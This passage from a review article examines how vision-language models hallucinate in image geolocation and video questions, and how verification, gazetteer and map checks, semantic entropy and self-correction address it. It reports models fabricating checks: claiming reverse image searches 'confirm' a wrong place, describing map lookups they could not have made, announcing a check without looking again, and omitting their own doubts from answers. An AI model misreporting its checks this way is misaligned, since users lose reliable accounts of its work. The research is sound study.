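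The model's attention to the image differed most between correct and hallucinated words in layers 11 to 20. In one example, the researchers compared the correct word "town" with the wrong word "sea" as continuations of the same text about the same picture. The model's internal states for the two words were similar in the early layers and diverged after layer 11. Its attention to the image was also weaker and more scattered for "sea".

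The model rarely used these moments to check itself. It reflected without prompting in only 4 of 63 cases, and when the researchers prompted it to reflect, it corrected itself in 8 of 72. In one attention trace, the model wrote "Let me check", but its attention to the image stayed low. Qian, Ma and colleagues call this pseudo-reflection. The trace shows that a model can announce a check without looking at the image again. It doesn't show how often this happens, and four unprompted reflections are too few to tell. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking in text problems usually accompanied a real shift in the predicted answer. Both findings can be true, because a model can change its answer in response to its own text without returning to the image.

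One proposed remedy is to bring the picture back. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Take-along Visual Conditioning, which carries compressed image information into critical stages of the reasoning. Qian, Ma and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to return to the picture by itself. Their method, V-STAR, has two parts. The first rewards the model for attending to the image in layers 11 to 20 at uncertain steps. The second, forced reflection, works on answers that contain a connecting word:

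1. The software sometimes adds an instruction to reflect after the model's first answer.
2. The model continues, and may revise that answer.
3. The software deletes the instruction but keeps the model's text.
4. The model trains on the result if the final answer is correct, so that it learns to check without being told.

A small extra reward goes to reflections that contain a natural marker such as "wait" and are followed by enough attention to the image.

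| Training | Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | Invented content (MMHalu, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 3.50 |
| Reward for correct answers | 69.7 | 3.81 |
| With the attention reward | 71.7 | 3.92 |
| With forced reflection | 71.6 | 3.99 |
| With both | 72.6 | 4.12 |

The reward for correct answers, used by itself, produced half of the gain on MMHalu and about a quarter of the gain on everyday scenes. Adding either part of the method separately produced most of the remaining gain on everyday scenes, so their effects overlap. On MMVP, the model scored 47.3 before training and 47.1 after, which is disappointing for a method meant to make a model attend more closely to images.

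After training, the model attended more to the image when it reflected. But the training rewarded this attention, and a model can attend to an image without using its content. A stronger test would alter the image just before the reflection and check whether the model detected the change.

### Videos that leave out the answer

A model that relies on the visual evidence should also stop when the evidence runs out. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with simulated scenes such as tumbling dice, seesaws and balls on ramps. They made 1,404 pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable version. In half of the pairs, a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before it happens. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question has no answer, for example because it asks about a ball of a colour that isn't there. The score is

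accuracy × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined)

where accuracy refers to the answerable versions and a negative difference counts as zero. A model that always answers scores zero, and so does one that always declines. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.292 out of a possible 1. Models typically noticed an impossible question about four times as often as they noticed missing footage.

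Pramono and colleagues call any answer to an unanswerable question a confabulation. They classified about 100 confabulations from each of six models and found that 87–99% were based on invented observations. Few were bad inferences from things the video showed.

The design makes a high share likely, because when a video stops too early, it is hard to explain which way a seesaw tipped without describing a movement that isn't there. The judges also counted hedged guesses as answers, so some of these "confabulations" may have expressed uncertainty. The standard prompt also encouraged guessing by telling the model that its output informed a robot's decisions in real time and asking for a final answer, with no mention of declining. A second prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

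| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, standard prompt | Declined when told to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 34% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, thinking version | 29% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, ordinary version | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 57% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 12% | 66% |

Thinking made Gemini decline more often under both prompts. It seemed to make Qwen decline less often under the standard prompt, and in about 24% of the thinking version's confabulations, the chain contained doubts that the answer omitted. Under the second prompt, however, Qwen's thinking version declined more often than the ordinary one. It could evidently still detect missing evidence while reasoning, but it often answered anyway unless instructed to decline. For GPT-5, high effort made little difference under the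 standard prompt and lowered the rate under the second.

The researchers also probed the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model. The probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, often even for a type of scene or question they had not been trained on. The best of these transfers scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing, but the weakest reached only 0.57. The probes remained accurate on questions where the model had confabulated. Strengthening the corresponding direction in the model's activity raised refusals of answerable questions from 11% to 54% under the second prompt, but only from 0% to 1% under the standard one. For this model, at least, weak attention to the picture can't be the whole explanation, because its internal activity reflected that something was missing even when it described the missing thing.

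### A Ferris wheel and a copy of the Eiffel Tower

In geolocation, a model can also look at the picture but give too much weight to one thing in it. Bellingcat found an example of this in 2025. That June, it ran 500 tests with 25 of its own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. Two months later, it repeated the test with 20 of the photographs and 24 models, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, reposted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Google's AI Mode came first. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn.

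One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models recognised the country, but many relied on the wheel and named Scheveningen, a better-known Dutch resort that also has one. The wheel alone did little to distinguish the two towns, but its position was evidence against Scheveningen, where the wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

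Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, call this landmark bias and measure it by masking the landmark. One of their examples is a structure resembling the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. Let L be the place that the landmark alone suggests and T the true place. They define

intensity = log P(L | whole picture) − log P(L | landmark masked)

harm = log [P(T | masked) / P(L | masked)] − log [P(T | whole) / P(L | whole)]

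In an invented example, a model gives Paris 80% and Las Vegas 10% when it sees the whole picture. When a mask covers the tower, it gives Paris 10% and Las Vegas 40%. The intensity is then log 8, or 2.1, and the harm is log 32, or 3.5, which means the tower multiplied the odds of Paris over Las Vegas by 32.

As with famous names, some of this pull is reasonable, since most pictures of such a tower come from Paris. The mistake is to favor Paris so strongly that palm trees and casino signs no longer count as evidence.

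Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 pictures with high scores on both measures and trained a model, also called HoloGeo, to resist the pull. The training rewards the model for naming the right country and city, covering several relevant regions of the picture, and reasoning that doesn't depend on one clue. HoloGeo placed 27.3% of the 3,000 pictures within 25 kilometres of their true location, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, placed 16.8%. GPT-4o, without this training, reached 30.5%.

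The way the test was built may explain part of the gain. A larger Qwen2.5-VL model selected the pictures, so they mislead that family in particular, and HoloGeo's training pictures come from the same two collections. At least one of the published comparisons also looks like a copying error, since an older system, TransLocator, has exactly the same three scores on this test as on a different one. But HoloGeo also improved from 35.0% to 47.3% on IM2GPS, an ordinary set with many landmarks, so it did more than learn to rely less on landmarks.

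### A correct guess dropped, and a search that made things worse

In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on EarthWhere, their benchmark of 810 pictures. For 500 panoramas, the model chose the country from four options, mostly neighbours. For the other 310 pictures, taken from videos in which people work out a location step by step, the model had to give a precise place.

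In one case, GLM-4.5V had to name the Chinese city in a photograph taken from an aeroplane. The correct answer was Dalian. The model's first guess was Xiamen. It then considered Qingdao and Dalian, but rejected Dalian because its coastline "is different", without giving a difference. It then wrote "Let me check" and listed facts about Xiamen, including its province, bay and islands. In the next sentence, it wrote only that the aerial view "might show that". The final answer treated the match with Xiamen as established.

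Qian, Chen and colleagues describe this as overthinking, in which the model inferred the right city and then rejected it after further reasoning. The chain reads more like a return to a first guess, since Xiamen came up before Dalian and the model never favoured Dalian. Either way, the model checked its guess by recalling what Xiamen is like, and the written chain didn't compare either coastline with the picture in any detail.

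In another case, GPT-4o correctly chose Chile for a rural scene when it had no web access, citing the trees and fences. With web search available, it said the landscape could be in Chile or Argentina and chose Argentina because such landscapes are common there. It had replaced a vague visual clue with a prior. One pair of answers could differ by chance, but GPT-4o's accuracy on the country questions fell by 13.2% with search, compared with an average drop of 1.7% across models. Search improved the street-level results by 6.5% on average. The street-level pictures had more detail than the country panoramas, which contained little that a model could search for.

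Moving from low to medium reasoning effort improved street-level answers, but high effort brought no further gain on average. On the country questions, high effort made o3 slightly better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

A third case concerns a 1950s photograph of a beach on the south coast of England. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google Search available, wrote that the long seawall looked Belgian. It then reported that reverse image searches "confirm" that the photograph shows Ostend, about 250 kilometres from the actual beach. Qian, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to incomplete searching, which may explain why the model missed the right beach but not why it reported a confirmation. No accurate source could have identified the picture as Ostend, so the model probably either made up the result or mistook pictures of a similar beach for a match.

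### Right places with invented checks

*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, April 2026) compared four ways of prompting nine models with private photographs that had never appeared online. The table gives the share of answers that named the correct city or precise place.

| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
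|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the location | 66% | 63% | 51% | 41% |
| Write out the reasoning | 63% | 66% | 49% | 37% |
| Think step by step, but give only the location | 66% | 63% | 63% | 51% |
| Alternate observations and inferences | 61% | 63% | 46% | 34% |

Di Gisi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the models and that writing it out makes their performance worse. The evidence is thin. They describe a set of 100 photographs, but every percentage they report matches a whole number out of 41, to within a point. If the scores do rest on 41 photographs, each one is worth 2.4 points, and most of the differences for the two best models amount to one or two photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement from 51% to 63% would amount to five. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gained almost as much from the third prompt, although it has no hidden thinking stage before it gives the location.

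The written chains reveal more than the scores. Given a photograph of a harbour in Marzamemi, Sicily, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Tyre in Lebanon under one prompt and a resort in Crete under another. It cited the palm trees both times, although they fit all three places. For the Cretan answer, it also relied on a red building on an islet, which it took for a particular Greek chapel.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a street in Copenhagen and a park in Milan under the prompt that alternates observations and inferences. Di Gisi and colleagues credit it with checking its clues against maps and Street View. But an "action" in their prompt meant only stating what an observation implied, and they mention no maps or other tools when describing the experiment. If the model had no such tools, the checks were fabricated, even though it named the right places. Similarly, in the GeoRC case, a model got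 the country right but described a map search it could not have made.

A model can therefore be accurate and still invent its reasons. It may recognise a place from the whole scene and then write an explanation that isn't tested when the location is scored. EarthWhere gives a rough measure of how closely a model's use of visual clues is related to the quality of its answer. Qian, Chen and colleagues listed the clues that people had used for each street-level picture and scored how many of them each model used, giving more weight to the more informative ones. The correlation between this score and answer quality ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, depending on the model. A stronger link may be hard to detect, because a model can find good clues that people missed, and GPT-5, which had the lowest correlations, shows only a summary of its reasoning.

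Models now locate photographs accurately enough for this to matter. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for up to 95% of the private photographs. In Bellingcat's October 2026 test, the best models placed more than half of the pictures within 25 kilometres. The two sets differ too much in difficulty to show a trend. The newer test also required only coordinates, so it can't show how often the best current models invent reasons for places they get right.

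## Checking a candidate place against gazetteers, maps and sources

If a model guesses Venice and searches for photographs of floods there, it will find plenty, because Venice often floods. It would find just as many if its own picture came from Valencia, so it is more useful to search for a fact that could rule Venice out. For example, the historic centre of Venice has no car traffic, and the photograph that misled Grok showed a number plate.

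The odds formula from the Valencia example shows the difference. When a candidate passes a check,

odds after = odds before × P(pass | candidate right) / P(pass | candidate wrong)

and when it fails, the same formula applies with "fail" in place of "pass". The search for Venetian floods succeeds in both cases, so the ratio is one and the odds stay the same. Suppose instead that a right candidate passes 95% of the time and a wrong one 10%. A pass then multiplies the odds by 9.5, and a failure divides them by 18. If no result could count against Venice, no result can count in its favour either.

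Forced reflection makes a model look at its picture again, but the model is still checking its own guess. A gazetteer, map or news source can provide evidence against the guess, as long as the query doesn't already assume the guess is right.

### Two towns called Hurricane

*Scalable Toponym Resolution with LLMs* (Hu, Kersten and Klan, 2025) gives an example from a local newspaper. Police in a town called Hurricane found two teenagers hiding under a railway bridge. GeoNames lists a Hurricane in Washington County, Utah, and another in Putnam County, West Virginia. The Utah town comes first because the list ranks exact matches by population, but the article also mentions a Putnam County dispatcher, which suggests the West Virginia town.

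A model that guessed Utah might search for "Hurricane Utah police". The results would fit the story, but so would the results for West Virginia. A query that separates the towns leaves out both states and asks for

places named Hurricane ∩ places in a county named Putnam

The Utah town fails the check and the West Virginia town passes. The county's name alone wouldn't be enough, because New York and Indiana also have a Putnam County.

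Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to make such comparisons. The prompt contains the article and up to 17 GeoNames candidates for each place name, and the model writes a full reference for every name at once. On the same 83,365 names as in their earlier work, it placed 93% within 161 kilometres of the correct location, compared with 90% for the earlier method with the same base model, and took 1.4 hours instead of 10.8. Hu and colleagues added the candidates, began resolving all the names in a text together and switched to faster software at the same time, so the candidates may not account for all of the three-point improvement.

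The list can also leave out the right place, because it ranks places only by spelling and population. Its seventeen entries can't cover the nearly 400 places called Victoria Park. The prompt includes a warning that the right address may be missing and an instruction to use the model's own knowledge as well. The model can then recover a place missing from the list, but it can also invent one.

### Searching a gazetteer from continent to city

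Horde-Vo and colleagues' system doesn't include a chatbot and uses the gazetteer's structure to limit the search. They gave each of their 51,249 places a short description from either the gazetteer or Wikipedia. A text encoder turned the descriptions into vectors, and did the same for each place name in an article together with about 50 words of context.

In an unconstrained search, the answer is the place whose description is most similar to the query. The constrained search works in steps:

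1. Rank the continents and keep the best three.
2. Rank the countries in those continents and keep 20.
3. Rank the provinces in those countries and keep 50.
4. Rank the cities or counties in those provinces and keep 100.
5. Choose the best match from everything kept, which may be a country or province if no smaller place fits better.

The table shows results for the Local-Global Lexicon, the collection of ambiguous names from small newspapers, with the Wikipedia descriptions.

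| Encoder | Right country, unconstrained | Right country, constrained | Within 161 km, unconstrained | Within 161 km, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 53% | 87% | 39% | 45% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 53% | 55% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 47% | 54% | 42% | 34% |

With gazetteer descriptions, BGE's accuracy at identifying the country rose from 26% to 84% on one set of news articles about epidemics. But two of the three encoders in the table got worse at finding the right area within a country. Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that encoders represent provinces poorly, so the search can discard the right province and every town in it. The scoring may also contribute, because an answer of "United States" counts as the right country for any American town, but the country's centre is more than 161 kilometres from most of them.

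CamCoder, an older model trained specifically to put place names on a map, placed 76% of the names within 161 kilometres of their correct locations, well ahead of every encoder. The constrained search made errors in parts of the United States, and in parts of western China it found the right country less than a quarter of the time. The search is better suited to listing candidates than to choosing among them.

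### Comparing a photograph with each candidate

Yin and colleagues check candidate locations against overhead images. They tested their method, DisasterTD, on 1,000 pictures that people posted during Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017. GPT-4o read the shop signs, street signs and other text in each picture, and a map service listed the possible locations. An image model then compared the picture with overhead images of each location, using street-level images to link the two views. The ambiguous names were mostly those of shops, such as McDonald's, and streets, rather than towns.

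| Names in the picture | Within 1 km, GPT-4o and map service | Within 1 km, DisasterTD |
|---|---|---|
| One clear name | 60% | 79% |
| One ambiguous name | 30% | 65% |
| Several clear names | 59% | 76% |
| Several ambiguous names | 32% | 62% |

The gain was largest for ambiguous names, as expected if the comparison separates places that share a name. An overhead image doesn't depend on the guess, so it can show that the guess is the wrong McDonald's. Matching images without names reached 57%, or 63% with street-level images, so the names helped too.

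However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. DisasterTD reportedly placed 52% of all the pictures within 100 metres, so the median error should be below 100 metres, but the paper gives it as 680 metres. The accuracy scores may count a picture as correct if any of several top candidates is close, while the median uses only the first. If so, the scores overstate how often the system's top candidate is right.

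For ambiguous names, DisasterTD returns whichever candidate looks most similar, so it can't reject all the candidates even when every one is wrong. Yin and colleagues found that the largest errors occurred mainly when the right location was missing or poorly represented, the candidates were far apart, or another street looked much the same.

### Agents that use maps

In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, test its hypotheses. The model could search a map for a business by name, look up details, and view street maps or satellite images around a candidate place. They tested it on 2,500 photographs from Chinese cities. The last two rows below combine their separate results for easy and hard photographs.

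| Version | Within 500 m | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 60% |
| Zooming in on the picture | 1% | 54% |
| Web search | 2% | 50% |
| Map tools | 16% | 45% |
| Map tools, after reinforcement learning | 19% | 73% |
| The same, with a model choosing among four attempts | 22% | 74% |

Before the extra training, map tools made exact answers much more common but also made the model more likely to miss by over 750 kilometres. Ji and colleagues blame misleading search results. A search for a shop's name can return the exact coordinates of a real shop with that name in the wrong city. The model then appears to have confirmed a precise location, though the search only showed that such a shop exists.

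Reinforcement learning, which gave higher rewards to answers closer to the true location, more than made up for the loss. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar photographs rather than from better checking. The test also favours map search. The photographs come from the mapping service AMAP, which also supplies one of the agent's two sets of map tools, so the businesses in them are probably easy to find there. Photographs of places missing from the map, such as a small village shop, would be a harder test.

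Vague queries cause similar trouble. *LocationAgent* (2026) describes an agent that must base every answer on retrieved evidence. With text search as its only search tool, it named the right city less often than the same model without tools. It tended to search for phrases like "cities with supertall skyscrapers", which match too many places to test any one of them. Image search worked better because the agent didn't have to reduce the picture to a phrase.

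*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoPAVE, an agent whose checks can explicitly reject a candidate place. Gemini 3 Flash proposes up to three places, each with a confidence score and labels for what is uncertain about it. Fixed rules use these labels to choose a check, such as reading a sign, searching the web or looking at nearby businesses on a map. Each result supports, refutes or refines a candidate, and a severe contradiction removes it. Gemini then uses the results to reassess the candidates.

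In one published case, the picture showed a wholesale market, and the agent considered a "Central de Abasto" in both Mexico City and Guadalajara. It initially preferred Mexico City, but rejected it because the businesses nearby on the map didn't fit the scene. Guadalajara, the right answer, passed the same check. The reason for rejecting Mexico City is doubtful, because its Central de Abasto is one of the largest wholesale markets in the world and its real surroundings should have fitted too. The model may have guessed the wrong coordinates for that market.

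Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on 2,524 street photographs.

| Version | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 14.9% | 54.7% | 78.8% |
| Several candidates, no checks | 12.7% | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| All checks except web search | 11.9% | 56.4% | 85.1% |
| All checks except maps | 13.6% | 57.5% | 84.3% |
| All checks except reading text | 15.2% | 58.9% | 85.3% |
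| Full system | 16.9% | 60.0% | 85.9% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy within 750 kilometres came from proposing several candidates, before any check. The checks mattered more within 500 metres, where they raised accuracy from 12.7% to 16.9%. Without web search, the remaining checks slightly lowered accuracy within 500 metres. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini, the full system barely improved on the model alone within 500 metres (2.8% to 2.9%), but gained more than nine points within 750 kilometres. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that verification prevents gross errors, though the Gemini results suggest that proposing several candidates may explain more of the gain.

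### Checking clues against experts' rules

*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoSkill, which uses written rules instead of a map. The researchers extracted 1,080 rules, which they call skills, from the reasoning of champion GeoGuessr players. The model lists the clues in a picture, retrieves relevant rules and arranges them from broad regions to precise places. Each major claim must rest on both a visible clue and a retrieved rule.

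Given a picture of a street in Andorra, GeoSkill retrieved rules that linked white stucco to rural Greece and a style of road sign to the Canadian prairies. It discarded them because they conflicted with the other evidence, including the Catalan word "Camí" on a street sign. But GeoSkill checks an answer only against its rules and the picture before giving it to the user. It uses outside search afterwards, to validate its records and revise the rules.

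On GeoRC, the benchmark with expert explanations, the full system placed 34% of scenes within 200 kilometres, compared with 24% without rules and 27% with random rules. The relevant rules clearly helped to locate the pictures, but they improved the explanations less, raising F1 from 56.9 to 60.3. The F1 measure is also questionable here, because Yang, Deng and colleagues report an F1 of 48.9 for GeoCLIP, which matches pictures to coordinates and gives no reasoning to score.

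### Removing the evidence for a claim

A model may also cite a source that doesn't support its claim. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, test for this by having the model split its chain into single claims and cite a labelled passage, or span, for each. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the evidence supports the claim, first with the cited span in place (p₁) and then with the span blanked out (p₀). The distance between two probabilities is

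D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

and a claim passes if

D(p₁, p₀) ≥ D(t, p₀)

where t is the required level of confidence, 0.75 in the main tests.

In the Hurricane story, suppose the claim "this is in West Virginia" cites the mention of Putnam County, and blanking out that mention lowers the claim's probability from 0.9 to 0.3. The claim passes because the distance, 0.79, exceeds the requirement of 0.43. If the claim "this is in Utah" cites the words "Hurricane police" and blanking them out lowers its probability only from 0.6 to 0.55, the audit flags the claim because the distance is 0.005, below the requirement of 0.09.

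The formula has a loophole, though. When p₀ is below the required level, any claim passes if p₁ reaches that level, however small the difference between them. A claim whose probability falls from 0.76 to 0.74 when the span is removed would pass, although the span hardly matters. Requiring a minimum difference as well would fix this.

Answers were right more often when the chain passed the audit. On an artificial task where Mistral-7B had to recall a value from far back in a long text, its answers were right 99.5% of the time when the chain passed and 63.7% when the audit flagged it. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B was right 81–83% of the time after a pass and 60–62% after a flag. But only 21–25% of the QuALITY chains passed. In the basic version, the audit flagged nearly three-quarters of the right answers, so a flag is a better reason to recheck an answer than to reject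 it.

As Karim and colleagues acknowledge, a pass doesn't prove that the chain produced the answer. A model could choose West Virginia first and then find the mention of Putnam County. The order matters less than whether the evidence supports the place to someone who only wants to know where the teenagers were.

The model must also use the verified fact when it answers. In another experiment, Karim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a value, then 1,024 tokens of filler that repeatedly mentioned a wrong one. The model never recalled the right value in 400 attempts. When the filler restated the right value every 128 tokens, it succeeded 399 times. The model was small, and the experimenters supplied the correct reminder. Still, the result fits the finding that models tend to follow whatever comes last, and it suggests that repeating a verified county just before the answer may help.

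### Repeated errors, missing names and cost

A source can support a false claim. A model that has placed the Enfield school in London could search for it there and find the London News North story, which makes the same mistake. The claim would pass an audit because the cited text does support it. If other sites copied the story, a search could return several pages that agree, but they would count as only one piece of evidence. Multiplying the odds once for each page would wrongly treat them as independent. Tracing the story back to Greenwich Time would be a better check.

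Missing entries cause the opposite error, where the right place fails the check. Horde-Vo and colleagues note that gazetteers often leave out historical names, local nicknames and names in other languages. Maps have gaps too. Suppose a map omits one shop in five, and a search near a candidate doesn't find the shop in the picture. That would happen 20% of the time at the right place and almost always at a wrong one, so the failed search should divide the candidate's odds by about five. That isn't enough to rule the candidate out, as GeoPAVE's veto would.

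Some checks take much longer than others. The speed that Hu and colleagues reported works out to about 0.06 seconds per place name. GeoSkill took 6 seconds for one attempt at a picture and 47 seconds for five. GeoPAVE's successive tool calls add delay, and DisasterTD has to compare images for every candidate, which becomes slow when a chain has many branches. A news site that processes thousands of stories could therefore look up every place name in a gazetteer and keep the slower checks for names that still fit more than one place.

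## Keeping rival candidates open, and declining to answer

A slow check is worth running only when more than one place is still possible, which a single chain of reasoning may not show. A chain that ends in "Enfield, Connecticut" looks the same whether the model would reach that town every time or only half the time, so running the model again helps to tell these cases apart.

### Ten chains instead of one

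Suppose someone gives a model the story about the school ten times, starting afresh each time. Five chains end in Enfield, Connecticut, four in Enfield, New Hampshire, and one in Enfield, London. Majority voting returns Connecticut, the most common answer, although it has only half the votes.

Semantic entropy measures the disagreement instead. Software groups the answers by meaning and computes

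H = −Σ p log p

where p is each group's share of the answers. With natural logarithms, shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give an H of 0.94. If all ten chains agree, H is zero, and if they name ten different towns, it is 2.30. A system can decline to answer, or start a slower check, whenever H exceeds some limit.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and grouped together answers that a second language model judged to imply each other. Given a right answer and a wrong one chosen at random, semantic entropy, computed over these groups, ranked the right one as more certain 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets. The figure was 69% for an ordinary entropy measure, which counts rewordings as disagreement.

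The software can group place names wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, "1998" and "1 October 1998" went into separate groups, so the measure flagged a confabulation although the answers differed only in precision. "Connecticut" and "Enfield, Connecticut" could be separated in the same way. Grouping different places together is a worse mistake. Ten answers of just "Enfield" would form one group with zero entropy, even if half the chains had placed the school in London. The model should therefore write out the county, state and country before the software compares answers.

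The samples also have to be complete chains. If the software keeps the first half of a chain and reruns only the rest, every sample contains any errors in the first half. Chakrabarti found a similar effect in long factual answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies between samples, was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run.

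A model's probability for its own final answer has the same weakness. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested open vision-language models on questions about pictures. When the models reasoned first, these probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where accuracy improved, because the reasoning had usually determined the answer before the model stated it. Agreement among ten separate samples remained a reliable sign that an answer was right, and often became more reliable.

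### When every chain is wrong in the same way

Agreement shows how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. In the invented Paris example, France stayed ahead of Texas by 10 to 1 because the French Paris is more famous, although the clues favoured Texas. Each chain therefore ends in France with a probability of 10/11. In a sample of ten chains, at least nine will agree on France 77% of the time, giving an entropy of 0.33 or less. Texas will almost never win the vote, and sampling more chains makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

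Voting generally strengthens whatever preference the model already has. With two candidates and eleven samples, the majority vote is right 75% of the time if the model picks the right town 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time if the model picks it 40% of the time. PopDebias at least targets an error that all the samples can share, by trying to remove the effect of fame.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) criticises semantic entropy for treating a wrong answer as reliable if every sample repeats it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy performed poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060, and the measure separated them with a score of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing.

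Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, searched five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for wrong answers to which the model had given an average token probability of at least 0.95. These errors were 10 to 35 times as common after the developers' instruction training as before it. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced such an error, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same false name.

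That percentage is less alarming than it seems, because much of the repetition comes from selecting near-certain answers, which a model will usually give again when asked. These near-certain errors also made up only about 5–16% of the trained models' wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on the original models but 0.51, barely better than guessing, after instruction training. This conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues, who got scores of 0.78 to 0.81 with instruction-trained models. Huang and colleagues describe resampling only the near-certain errors. If the 0.51 comes from those questions, it is unsurprising, because semantic entropy detects errors by measuring disagreement among answers, and near-certain answers show little disagreement.

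Results from larger models are more encouraging. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. Each share of wrong answers below is the difference between two published scores.

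| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Using just two samples removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the other. So most of the errors in those three models did not repeat from one sample to the next, at least on obscure facts. The method also lowered the share of right answers by between 3 and 13 percentage points.

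Huang and colleagues used a stricter standard, looking for methods that kept at least 97% of right answers. Under that standard, voting among ten chains removed only 6.8% of a small Llama model's near-certain errors. Ten chains also take roughly ten times as much compute as one, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less compute.

### Asking a model to correct itself

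An approach that takes less computation is to show the model its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models often failed to repair their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, cites later work suggesting that the main difficulty is finding the mistake, not fixing it.

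A 2024 experiment by Sedova and colleagues showed that models can be unreliable at checking their own facts. The researchers asked six models for facts about ambiguous names, then asked each model whether its own facts were true. None confirmed them all. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that date as his birthday. The models were also more likely to confirm facts about their preferred meaning of a name. If the same is true of places, a model might be more likely to reject a correct answer of Enfield, Connecticut, than a wrong answer of London.

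Asking more recent small models to re-evaluate their answers can still do more harm than good. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it removed 4.9% of a Llama 3 model's near-certain errors but 18.6% of its right answers. Llama 3.1 kept only 1.9% of its right answers, probably because it treated the request itself as a sign that its answers were wrong.

Zhou tried to improve self-correction by adding structure. Qwen3-8B had up to five attempts at each of 100 questions from HotpotQA. After a failed attempt, the software notified the model that its answer was wrong, and the model wrote a reflection to use in the next attempt. It could write freely in one version, while in the other the software allowed only text that fitted a form requiring one of five error types and a rule for correcting the error.

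The form lowered accuracy from 50% to 38%. It turned 23 right answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into right ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). In 96 of its 100 first reflections, the model identified the format of its answer as the problem, rather than its reasoning. In 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of attempts.

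Some of those diagnoses were correct, though. The scoring rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries", and the form fixed this when free reflection had not. Zhou also chose 55 of the questions because free reflection had solved them and 45 because it had failed, so some answers would probably have changed in both directions even with the same format. The study shows that a rigid format can add errors in one small model, but it provides little evidence about how well such a format would help a larger model notice a wrong town.

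Having the model reason again from the beginning looks more promising. In the conflict tests, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence far more often when it did this and treated the old chain as notes that might be wrong.

### A prompt that asks for several candidates

A prompt can also tell the model to consider several places before it chooses one. The best-known example is a long prompt that the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote for o3 in 2025. It presents the task as a round of GeoGuessr and gives a procedure that includes listing several candidates. Many people who tried the prompt were impressed by how well o3 located their photographs.

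Hardly anyone compared the "GeoGuessr" prompt for o3 with a short prompt. In 2026, Goedecke ran o3 with both prompts on 200 photographs from three public collections and reported the results in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*.

| Prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
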